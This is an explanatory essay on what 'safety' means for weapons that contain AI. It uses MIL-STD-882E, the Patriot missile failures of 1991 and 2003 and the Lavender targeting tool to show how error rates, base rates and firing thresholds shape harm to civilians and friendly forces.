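# Evaluating the Safety of Systems Whose Intended Function Is Harm

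## What "safe" can mean for a weapon

Safety evaluation means estimating how likely a system is to hurt someone and deciding whether that likelihood is low enough. For most products, such as lifts, pacemakers and passenger aircraft, the aim is simply that they hurt nobody. Weapons are the exception, because people build them to injure and destroy. Armed forces still run safety programmes for their weapons and publish safety standards. Some of those weapons now contain software that helps select what or whom to attack.

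American weapon engineers start from a definition of safety that, read literally, makes every working weapon unsafe. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard known as MIL-STD-882E, defines safety as "freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness", damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. A loaded rifle is a condition that can cause death. So is a missile on its launcher, and improving the missile makes it more likely to kill.

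The same standard's definitions of "hazard" and "mishap" exclude the harm a weapon is meant to do. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an "unplanned" event ending in death, injury or damage, and a mishap is an event that results in "unintentional" death, injury or damage. Engineers rate each risk by combining the severity of the possible mishap with its probability, and any mishap that could kill goes into the top severity category, "Catastrophic". If a shell kills the soldiers it was aimed at, their deaths are not a mishap and do not count towards the rating. Rodriguez (2012) explained in *MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation on the wording, that "unplanned" was added to emphasise that mishaps are typically not planned events. Environmental damage from a planned event also counts as a mishap, an exception made so that environmental specialists could use the same method. A firing exercise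 that poisons a stream exactly as forecast is therefore a mishap.

Definitions of AI safety also depend on intention. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines it as a system's property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes", and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) collects several older definitions based on unintended behaviour. The qualification matters little for a chatbot or a delivery robot, since hardly anyone wants either of them to injure people. For a weapon, whether a harm counts as a safety failure depends almost entirely on whether it was intended, and the qualification leaves open whose intention counts. If a programmer writes software that attacks anything shaped like a tank, and it attacks a bulldozer, the software has run as written, but the crew that launched the weapon did not intend to attack a bulldozer.

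Even specialists can be inconsistent about whether safety covers the harm a system is intended to cause. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that safety concerns the failures that arise while a system tries to meet its intent, "and not the intent itself". Later in the paper, they include hazardous effects "due to the system intent itself" among the things that safety must prevent. The two statements rarely conflict for a power station, but they do for a bomb because its intended function is to cause harm.

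### Four outcomes

Each time a weapon, or the software that guides its users, has to tell a target from everything else, one of four things happens.

| Outcome | What the system does | Who suffers harm |
|---|---|---|
| Target hit | Attacks a real target | The enemy, as intended; sometimes civilians close by |
| Target missed | Fails to recognise a real target or threat (false negative) | Friendly troops or civilians whom the target goes on to attack; nobody, if it posed no threat |
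| Non-target hit | Attacks a person or object that is not a target (false positive) | Civilians, friendly troops, or enemies whom the law protects, such as the wounded |
| Non-target spared | Leaves a person or object alone, rightly | Nobody |

A false positive is treating a person or object as a target when it is not one, and a false negative is failing to treat a real target or threat as one. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) names both as sources of firing mistakes in its example of a targeting system that recognises faces. The table leaves out bad aim. A munition may miss a target that the system identified correctly and harm whoever is where it lands.

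A self-driving car also has four possible outcomes: it brakes for a pedestrian, fails to brake for one, brakes for a plastic bag, or drives on along an empty road. An injury never counts as a success. The same is true of an insulin pump, which hurts the patient only when the dose is wrong. Someone testing the car or the pump can therefore add up the injuries and count the total against the product. For a weapon, that total would mix successes with failures, and a weapon that injures nobody may simply not work. The tester first has to sort the injuries, which requires knowing who was a lawful target, and a sensor reading does not settle that. Conn and colleagues ask, for instance, whether a recognition system could tell that a person is wounded or surrendering.

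Medicine does involve some intended harm. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, gives the example of a surgeon's incision, which the expected benefit may justify. But the injured patient also hopes to benefit and has normally agreed to the incision, whereas a weapon harms one party to benefit another. Habli defines safety as freedom from *unacceptable* risk, asks to whom the risk must be acceptable, and wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to have a part in the decision. Under MIL-STD-882E, an official accepts the risk, and a representative of the weapon's users must agree to the more serious risks, but civilians who live near a target have no such representative.

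How much each kind of error matters depends on the weapon. If a ship's defensive gun overlooks an incoming missile, the crew may die, so its designers will tolerate some false alarms. A drone that hunts supply trucks far behind the front can let a doubtful truck go with little consequence. The base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system looks at, also matters. Where targets are rare, a system that seldom errs can still hit more non-targets than targets because it looks at so many non-targets.

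### Three meanings of "safe"

Safety engineers call a weapon safe if it takes no unintended action. It does not explode in storage, launch itself or attack something its crew did not mean to attack. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) describes the American review of weapons for joint use by the military services, which covers storage, handling, transport and use throughout the weapon's life. Hall's main concern about autonomous weapons is unintended engagement, the use of force against a person or object that the operators did not mean to attack.

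Nuclear weapons illustrate this meaning most clearly. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, such a weapon must always detonate on an intended target when the President authorises it, and never otherwise. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, gives the American limits, which date from 1968. Before the crew sends the signal that prepares a bomb for arming, the probability that a malfunction sets off a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over the bomb's lifetime under normal conditions, or one in a million in any single accident. Neither limit restricts how many people an authorised detonation may kill.

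"Always" also conflicts with "never". Weaver points out that any switch added to prevent an accidental explosion is one more part that can fail and stop the weapon from working when its owners want it to. MIL-STD-882E allows for the same trade-off, since it defines the aim of system safety as acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost". In a weapon that recognises its own targets, the trade-off depends on how much evidence the software needs before it attacks. If the designers lower that threshold, the weapon will miss fewer threats and hit more bystanders.

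Recognition software also stretches the engineers' meaning of "safe", because it can err while every part works. Civilian engineers already have a standard for this kind of harm, ISO 21448. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains that the standard addresses risk from performance limits and foreseeable misuse "even without system failure". A recognition system can misclassify a bus as a missile launcher without having any fault that a technician could find. A weapon with a faultless fuze and launcher can therefore still produce unintended engagements.

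Military lawyers ask whether people can use the weapon lawfully, and whether they do. Three duties matter most, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces them to Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions:

- Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Military writers also call it discrimination.
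- Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive against the expected military advantage.
- Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to verify targets and reduce civilian harm.

These duties can all be met even when civilians die. Proportionality allows deaths that the commander foresees, provided they are not excessive, and is judged by what the commander expected rather than by the outcome. Engineers classify deaths differently, asking only whether the harm was intended. In Hall's account, authorised counsel carry out a legal review of each new weapon, separately from the engineers' safety endorsement. Article 36 of the same Protocol requires a review of this kind.

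Defenders of precision weapons use "safe" comparatively, to mean that the weapon does less wrongful harm than whatever the army would otherwise have used, perhaps a heavier bomb or a frightened soldier. This meaning is attractive because it concerns consequences, and an army that is going to attack anyway may spare lives by switching to a weapon that is far from perfect. Khlaaf and Myers West reject the argument as it stands for AI. They describe the military systems on offer as untested and prone to failure, and they refuse to use average human performance as the standard because AI failures differ unpredictably from human ones. The lack of testing is the stronger point, since a comparison needs measurements of both the weapon and its alternative. The difference in failure modes does not by itself rule out a comparison, because civilian deaths can be counted whatever their cause. But it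 does make averages risky to rely on, since a flaw in recognition software, unlike most misjudgements by a single soldier, is repeated in every copy.

The American standard has moved somewhat beyond the engineers' meaning. In September 2023 the Department of Defense issued a change to MIL-STD-882E that added civilian harm. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, quotes the new definition of civilian harm, which covers civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects that result from military operations. The definition does not include the word "unintentional", so it also covers deaths that a commander foresaw and accepted. Under the plan behind the change, safety reviews would consider features like an abort after launch and an explosive yield that the crew can reduce. Yet Hales lists no new definition of safety, hazard or mishap, and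 it is hard to see how an engineer would score a foreseen civilian death in a risk table that covers only mishaps. The wording may not be final, since DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend a further revision.

### One drone, several verdicts

A hypothetical weapon shows how much the meanings of "safe" can differ. Suppose an army buys a drone that circles over a few square kilometres, looks for tanks and dives on any it finds. This is an autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Lundgren and Wood (2026) note in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Pentagon's version of this definition also covers missile interceptors and even landmines. If the drone only sent pictures of suspected tanks to an officer who chose what to strike,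 it would be part of a decision-support system, software that proposes targets or actions to people, who decide. Conn and colleagues warn that such systems may significantly increase civilian deaths even though humans remain in charge.

On its first mission, the drone works perfectly. It finds the only tank in its area, which is broken down and has no crew, and destroys it. The commander knows that forty people are queuing at a clinic beside the tank, and the blast kills most of them. An engineer who looks only for malfunctions and wrong targets has nothing to report. A lawyer would very probably call the attack unlawful, because the expected deaths were excessive compared with the gain from destroying a tank that could not move.

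Back at the depot, another drone of the same type explodes in its crate and kills two loaders. This is a Catastrophic mishap, so the drone clearly fails the engineers' test. The explosion breaks none of the three legal duties, because nobody was carrying out an attack.

Suppose the drone recognises nine tanks in ten and mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a tank. Over a stretch of desert with fifty tanks and fifty civilian vehicles, it will destroy about forty-five tanks per mission and one civilian vehicle every two missions or so. Over a town with ten tanks and two thousand civilian vehicles, it will destroy about nine tanks and twenty civilian vehicles per mission. The drone's error rates are the same in both places, but the base rate of tanks among vehicles falls from one half in the desert to about one in two hundred in the town. A commander who knew these figures and sent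 the drone over the town anyway would struggle to argue that the attack respected the principle of distinction.

A defender of the drone could still call it the safer choice if the army would otherwise have shelled the town and wrecked sixty civilian vehicles. Compared with infantry who hold their fire when in doubt, and who destroy five tanks and two civilian cars, the drone looks much worse for civilians and better only at destroying tanks. Compared with no attack, it is worse for every civilian on the road that day. The answer depends on what the army would really have done without the drone, and the people making the comparison often want the drone.

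All these verdicts depend on knowing the error rates, which come from tests, each run under particular operating conditions such as the terrain, the weather, the kinds of target and the enemy's behaviour. A common source is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets buyers compare systems. The army would learn little about a system's error rates in the town from a benchmark made of desert photographs. Khlaaf and Myers West make this criticism of general-purpose benchmarks and contrast them with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

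A safety case goes further, giving a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides the broader family of assurance cases into claims about what would be acceptable, evidence that bears on them, and an argument that connects the two. For the drone, "acceptably safe" could be the conclusion of three quite different arguments. Evidence about the fuze would support a claim that the drone will not explode in its crate, but not a claim that it can tell a tank from a bus.

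### Whether "safety" is the wrong word

Some readers will object to calling any weapon "safe". Weaver concedes that a "safe" nuclear weapon sounds at first like "a bit of an oxymoron", before explaining what engineers mean by it. One can push the objection further than Weaver does, because the word ordinarily reassures people. A minister who tells the public that a new weapon has passed its safety tests may leave the impression that it threatens only the guilty, when the tests may have shown only that it does not explode in storage. The three meanings also leave out the purpose for which someone uses the weapon. Conn and colleagues observe that a drone with good facial recognition might help its owner strike a terrorist more effectively, or help a dictator terrorise citizens. Better recognition would reduce false positives in both cases, but it would not help the dictator's victims.

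The case for keeping the word "safe" is mostly practical. Loaders, pilots and people who live near an arsenal have an interest in weapons that do not go off by accident, and the discipline that protects them has been called safety engineering for decades. Khlaaf and Myers West are critical of loose talk about safety, but they want to hold the defence industry to the older, stricter sense of the term rather than abandon it. American nuclear engineers have a partial substitute in "surety", which covers safety, security and control together and sounds less like a promise that nobody will get hurt. "Surety" has not caught on outside the nuclear field, and a buyer who reads that an AI-enabled weapon is "safe" still has to ask which accidents, which laws or which alternative the seller has in mind.

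## The Patriot missile: one weapon, two kinds of fatal error

The Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system that the US Army first fielded in 1984 and still uses against aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. Each battery has a radar, a control station with a computer, and eight launchers. In 1991 a battery in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi missile, a false negative, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries made two false positive errors, shooting down two friendly aircraft and killing three aircrew. Official investigators examined all three events and published at least a summary of each.

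### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

Engineers designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected crews to move often and run the system for only a few hours in one place, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In the Gulf War, the Army kept its batteries in fixed positions, left them running, and used them against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound.

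When the Patriot's radar detects a likely Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. This area of sky is called the "range gate". The computer processes only signals from inside the gate and treats an object that appears there as a confirmed Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer discards the signals that would have confirmed the threat.

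The gate drifted because of an error in converting clock time to seconds. The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1. That number has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer's 24-bit registers held a truncated value. Skeel calculates in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the stored value was too small by about one part in a million, which adds up to 0.34 seconds over 100 hours.

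Skeel, a computer scientist, noticed that a slow clock could not be the whole explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both clock readings are slow by the same tiny fraction, the difference between them is still almost exact. He learned that programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine to cope with fast missiles, but not everywhere the program needed it. The computer was subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled. By GAO's figures, the gate had shifted 687 metres after 100 hours.

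The Army had two weeks' warning of the fault. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of running. The system loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50 per cent, which at that rate takes about 20 hours, but officials did not calculate this limit. They assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. On 25 February the battery guarding Dhahran air base had been running for over 100 hours. It never engaged the Scud, which hit a barracks. The new software arrived the next day. Restarting the system, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

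Even with a correct clock, the battery might not have intercepted the Scud. The Army's project manager had claimed success against 70 per cent of Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind the claim did not support it.

Dhahran is also hard to classify as a safety failure if safety means the absence of unintended harm. The Patriot itself harmed nobody there, and a count of that battery's unintended engagements would be zero.

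### Two aircraft in 2003

By 2003 the Army had come to rely on the Patriot's automatic mode. As Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*, the system fires in this mode unless an operator stops it, whereas in semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system meant for the opening salvo of a nuclear war, and the Army's original guidance told Patriot crews not to use it. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step, and after 1991 the Army came to trust the automatic mode. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, thought the Army trusted it too much and warned of trouble in a 1992 paper.

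The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time (22 March in London). The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent over Kuwait, a Patriot computer misclassified it as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile heading straight for the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

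The inquiry found several causes. The programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world and were "very broad", so a descending jet could match them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that every coalition aircraft used, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent.

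On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home, White named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns. Accounts of the cause differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays the official summary, in which a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which recorded a missile track. A second battery then made the same mistake. This agreement made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two missiles launched.

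In Hawley's account, radar interference had produced a false missile track. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had put launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing. The battalion's officer in charge ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to White's aircraft. The accounts disagree about whether anyone decided to fire, which matters a good deal for the remedy.

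There was nearly a fourth disaster. According to the AI Incident Database, an American F-16 pilot learned that a radar had targeted him, mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at the Patriot battery it belonged to.

The Patriot did well against enemy missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot batteries engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none caused damage or deaths.

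### The arithmetic of firing

Decision theory gives a rule for when to fire. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general principle that the best option is the one with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum of each possible cost multiplied by its probability. Let p be the probability that an object is hostile, C_FP the cost of firing at a friendly object, and C_FN the cost of not firing at a hostile one. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

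Firing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding fire is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The crew should fire when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false positive is four times as harmful as a false negative, the threshold for firing is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. At a probability of 0.75, the expected harm is 0.25 × 4 = 1 from firing and 0.75 from holding fire, so the crew should hold fire. At 0.85, the expected harm is 0.6 from firing and 0.85 from holding fire, so the crew should fire.

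The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed thresholds cannot guarantee error rates when a classifier's probabilities are overconfident. The Patriot crews of 2003 worked from a symbol on a screen, without explicit probabilities.

It helps to separate what the sensors show from how common hostile objects are. The likelihood ratio (LR) is the number of times likelier a given reading would be from a hostile object than from a friendly one. Write π for the base rate of hostile objects. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the object is hostile are LR × π / (1 − π), and the crew should fire when those odds exceed C_FP / C_FN. The rule becomes

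LR > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π

Doctors face the same problem when they choose the cutoff for a blood test. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) derives the cutoff from the prevalence of the disease and how much harm each kind of error does.

In 2003 friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board compared the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition sorties and called this a "4,000-to-1" ratio of friends to enemies. If both kinds of error are equally bad and one object in 4,000 is hostile, the rule requires a likelihood ratio above 3,999. If a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, the requirement rises to about 16,000. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives a less extreme example from predicting violent crime, where a tool needs a ratio of 99 for even half its warnings to be right at a base rate of 1 per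 cent.

A detector that catches 99 per cent of missiles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of aircraft is 99 times as likely to flag a missile as an aircraft. If only one in 4,000 objects in the sky were a missile, it would still raise about forty false alarms for each missile. Similarly, when software names people as targets, the share named in error is larger when real targets are rare.

Evidence of several thousand to one is possible, since few friendly aircraft move like a ballistic missile. In 2003, the Patriots fired at all nine missiles and brought down two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, which gives a rough likelihood ratio of 20,500. Yet even with an error rate of about one in 20,000 sorties, two of the eleven targets, or nearly one in five, were friendly. Sorties may also be the wrong unit, because the Board thought that Patriots, with some 60 batteries operating, could have observed friendly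 aircraft millions of times.

The same arithmetic shows why an unanswered IFF challenge can be weak evidence. If one friendly aircraft in fifty fails to reply, a missing reply favors a hostile target over a friendly one by at most 50 to 1, and the Board found that the encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly". Agreement between batteries can also mislead. Two independent readings worth 60 to 1 each combine to 3,600 to 1, but if the same interference or software flaw caused both, the second adds almost nothing.

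Correct decisions can also lead to losses. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) accounts for this by using the loss from a false positive minus that from correctly holding back, and the loss from a false negative minus that from correctly acting. If an interceptor stops only half the missiles it is fired at, firing correctly saves only half of C_FN, the loss from a false negative. When the two errors lead to equal losses, this raises the threshold for firing from one half to two thirds. Doubts about the Patriot's success rate in 1991 therefore also made it unclear when firing was worthwhile.

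### Who sets the weights

The formula does not specify how heavily to weigh each kind of error. An engineer can measure how often a radar confuses a jet with a missile and estimate how many people a warhead might kill, but no measurement will determine how much danger an American officer may impose on British airmen to protect American soldiers.

If nobody else sets the weights, engineers set them when they choose a firing threshold. Any threshold t implies that a wrong shot is t / (1 − t) times as bad as a missed missile. Firing at a probability of 0.1 therefore implies that a missed missile is nine times as bad as a wrong shot, whether or not anyone chose that figure. Whoever wrote the broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles made such a choice, and the British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

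The people who benefit from a low threshold for firing are often not the people it endangers. In 2003 the Patriots protected troops on the ground, while aircrew risked being shot down by mistake. After White's death the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get approval when a ballistic missile is incoming, so the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. The radar and software had not changed, but the service whose pilots were at risk now controlled the decision to fire.

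The right threshold also changes with circumstances. The base rate rises in a raid. If one object in four is hostile and the costs are equal, the required likelihood ratio is 3 instead of 3,999. The costs can change too. In 2003 the coalition feared chemical warheads, which would make a miss far worse. But Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriots deliberately held fire against six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were expected to land. No single value of C_FN would have been right for both kinds of missile.

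Either kind of error may harm civilians, and so may a correct decision to fire. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the shooting down of airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020 alongside the Patriot cases. On 9 March 2026 an explosion over a neighbourhood in Bahrain injured 32 people. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair conclude in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* that a Patriot interceptor, probably American, caused most of the damage. They think it most likely misfired after the battery launched two interceptors at one incoming target, while Bahraini authorities say it hit a drone. On either account, the decision to fire may have been correct even though people on the ground were injured.

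There are reasons to weigh these groups differently. A commander answers for the lives of his own troops, and an ally whose aircraft keep getting shot down may stop flying. Airline passengers, unlike soldiers, have not agreed to take part in the fighting. These reasons conflict, and commanders who answer to governments should weigh them when they issue rules of engagement. The engineers' job is to show the commanders how much harm each choice would do to each group.

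### The case for firing early

The death tolls seem to support a low threshold for firing defensive weapons. The missed Scud killed 28 people and the Tornado shot killed two. If those deaths measured the harm of each kind of error, crews should fire whenever the chance that an object is hostile exceeds 2 / (2 + 28), or about 7 per cent, even though many such objects are probably friendly. Time pressure also favours a low threshold, because a crew that waits for certainty about a missile aimed at its own radar may lose the radar, and with it the defence of everyone nearby. Even Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a saturation attack, in which too many missiles arrive together for operators to check each one.

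The experience of 2003 suggests several replies. If a mistaken shot kills 2 people, a missed missile kills 28, and one object in 4,000 is hostile, the evidence must still favour "hostile" by about 286 to 1 to justify firing. The figure of 28 also comes from an exceptionally bad hit, whereas the rule calls for the average harm from a missile that gets through. Crews can often wait, too, and a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* criticises methods that force a decision in every case. Waiting adds little risk when one doubtful track approaches on a quiet night, though it can be fatal in a raid.

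Wrong shots can also lead to misses. Within two weeks, a policy of firing early had led to the Air Force's ban, under which the defence could hardly fire at all and troops were exposed to any ballistic missile that followed. A low threshold for firing is easiest to justify against ballistic missiles in a heavy attack, and hardest against objects that fly like aircraft when many friendly aircraft are nearby. Some of the best remedies don't change the threshold, and they reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Repairing the clock reduces misses, and a reliable IFF system reduces wrong shots.

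### Automatic mode, training and tests

The Defense Science Board called the Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and said that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Board thought this design would suit heavy missile attacks, but not nine missiles in thirty days among thousands of friendly flights. The British inquiry found that the Army had taught crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had focused on generic threats and neglected false alarms. According to Hawley, an American board criticised the reliance on "rote drills".

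The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. He quotes an Army general's description of the job: "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." If a crew lacks the skill to overrule the system, the system is fully automatic in practice, regardless of official procedure. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not make the courses substantially longer.

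False positives also occur when a person decides to fire. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew survived. Air Data News later summarised reports that a Kuwaiti fighter jet fired the shots. In December, an American aircraft shot down an American F-16, whose pilot ejected. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that the Pentagon will call such events "Incorrect Targeting" instead of "friendly fire".

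Testing failed differently in the two wars. Nobody had expected the Patriot to run for days, and the Army carried out an endurance test only after Dhahran. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders because they feared these might shut the system down, while the Israelis used them and found the drift. Before the 2003 war, there had been warnings. The IFF system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Hawley adds that operational tests after the Gulf War had produced some of the same kinds of incident.

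Rare errors are also hard to measure. A trial with a few target missiles in an empty sky can reveal misses but almost nothing about wrong shots. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system wrongly engages fewer than one friendly aircraft in 4,000, testers need about 12,000 independent friendly passes without an error. Simulators can supply that many, but the simulated transponders must fail as often as real ones do. Pentagon rules for autonomous weapons now call for realistic testing, which has to include surprises. Hawley reports that in later tests of Patriot upgrades, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

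## Lavender and the naming of people as targets

Lavender, a tool of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), deals with individual people in Gaza, whereas the Patriot classifies objects in the sky. Israeli intelligence officers have described Lavender as software that rates how likely each resident is to be a militant, while the army calls it a database. In both accounts people approve the strikes, so Lavender is a decision-support system. Lawyers disagree about whether such software needs a weapons review.

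### Two accounts of one system

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from six intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. In April 2024, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported their anonymous accounts in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. The officers said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. One officer said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak, the list of potential targets held about 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior.

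About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and judged that it was right about 90 per cent of them. The army then allowed officers to act on the ratings without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man, because the army assumed that the military wings had no women. If so, the officer could approve the bombing of the man's home, subject to an estimate of civilian deaths.

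The army rejects this account. Its statement, printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), says that Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. The army denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one, and says its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions. According to GPS Daily's *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*, an army spokesman added that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every target.

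The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The army mostly describes its rules, and the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war, so a directive could have required independent verification while officers checked each target for 20 seconds. The accounts are harder to reconcile on whether the army uses software to predict who is a militant. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a machine that learns from data on known Hamas operatives and rates other Palestinians by how closely they resemble them. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. The army's denial may mean that software ranks people and only analysts "identify" them. If so, it does not establish how much the analysts relied on the ranking.

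Later reports have added witnesses and criticism. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza, Lavender among them, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The Jerusalem Post described a debate among senior Israeli officers about the quality of intelligence gathered by AI and whether its recommendations received enough scrutiny. In September 2026 the film *'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) added testimony from 24 soldiers by its directors' count, most of them intelligence officers. The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims* reports that officers in the film describe an AI-assisted system that used data from thousands of hacked phones.

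The IDF replied that nobody can verify who the film's witnesses are or whether they served in the army. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, reports that the army again denied letting AI select targets. The army's own article on Lavender (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026) presents the tool as part of ordinary intelligence processing and also objects to the unidentified sources. Anonymity weakens the testimony, though soldiers who describe secret operations have obvious reasons to hide their names. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (2024), from the British defence think tank RUSI, observed that outsiders could not fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems, and the 90 per cent figure still rests on the officers' word.

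### Learning from a few known cases

Woodcock, an international lawyer, and Rehak, a computer scientist, explain how they think Lavender works in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their research paper on the software. Rehak calls the method positive-unlabelled learning. The developers start with data on a few confirmed militants, the "positives". Everyone else is unlabelled, meaning nobody has established whether they are militants. The software looks for patterns that set the known militants apart, such as whom they call or where they travel, and then scores everyone else by how closely they match.

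This method suits an army that knows some of its enemies and wants to find the rest, but it makes errors hard to measure. An unlabelled person with a high score could be an undiscovered fighter or a civilian who happens to live like one, and the training data cannot show which. To find out, someone has to investigate a sample of these people using other evidence, because investigators who rely on the same phone records as the software will tend to repeat its mistakes.

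A score of 80 may also mean only that a person resembles known militants more closely than most people do, not that there is an 80 per cent chance the person is a militant. Woodcock describes the score as expressing membership in militant groups or "closeness" to them, so a militant's brother could score highly without being a militant himself.

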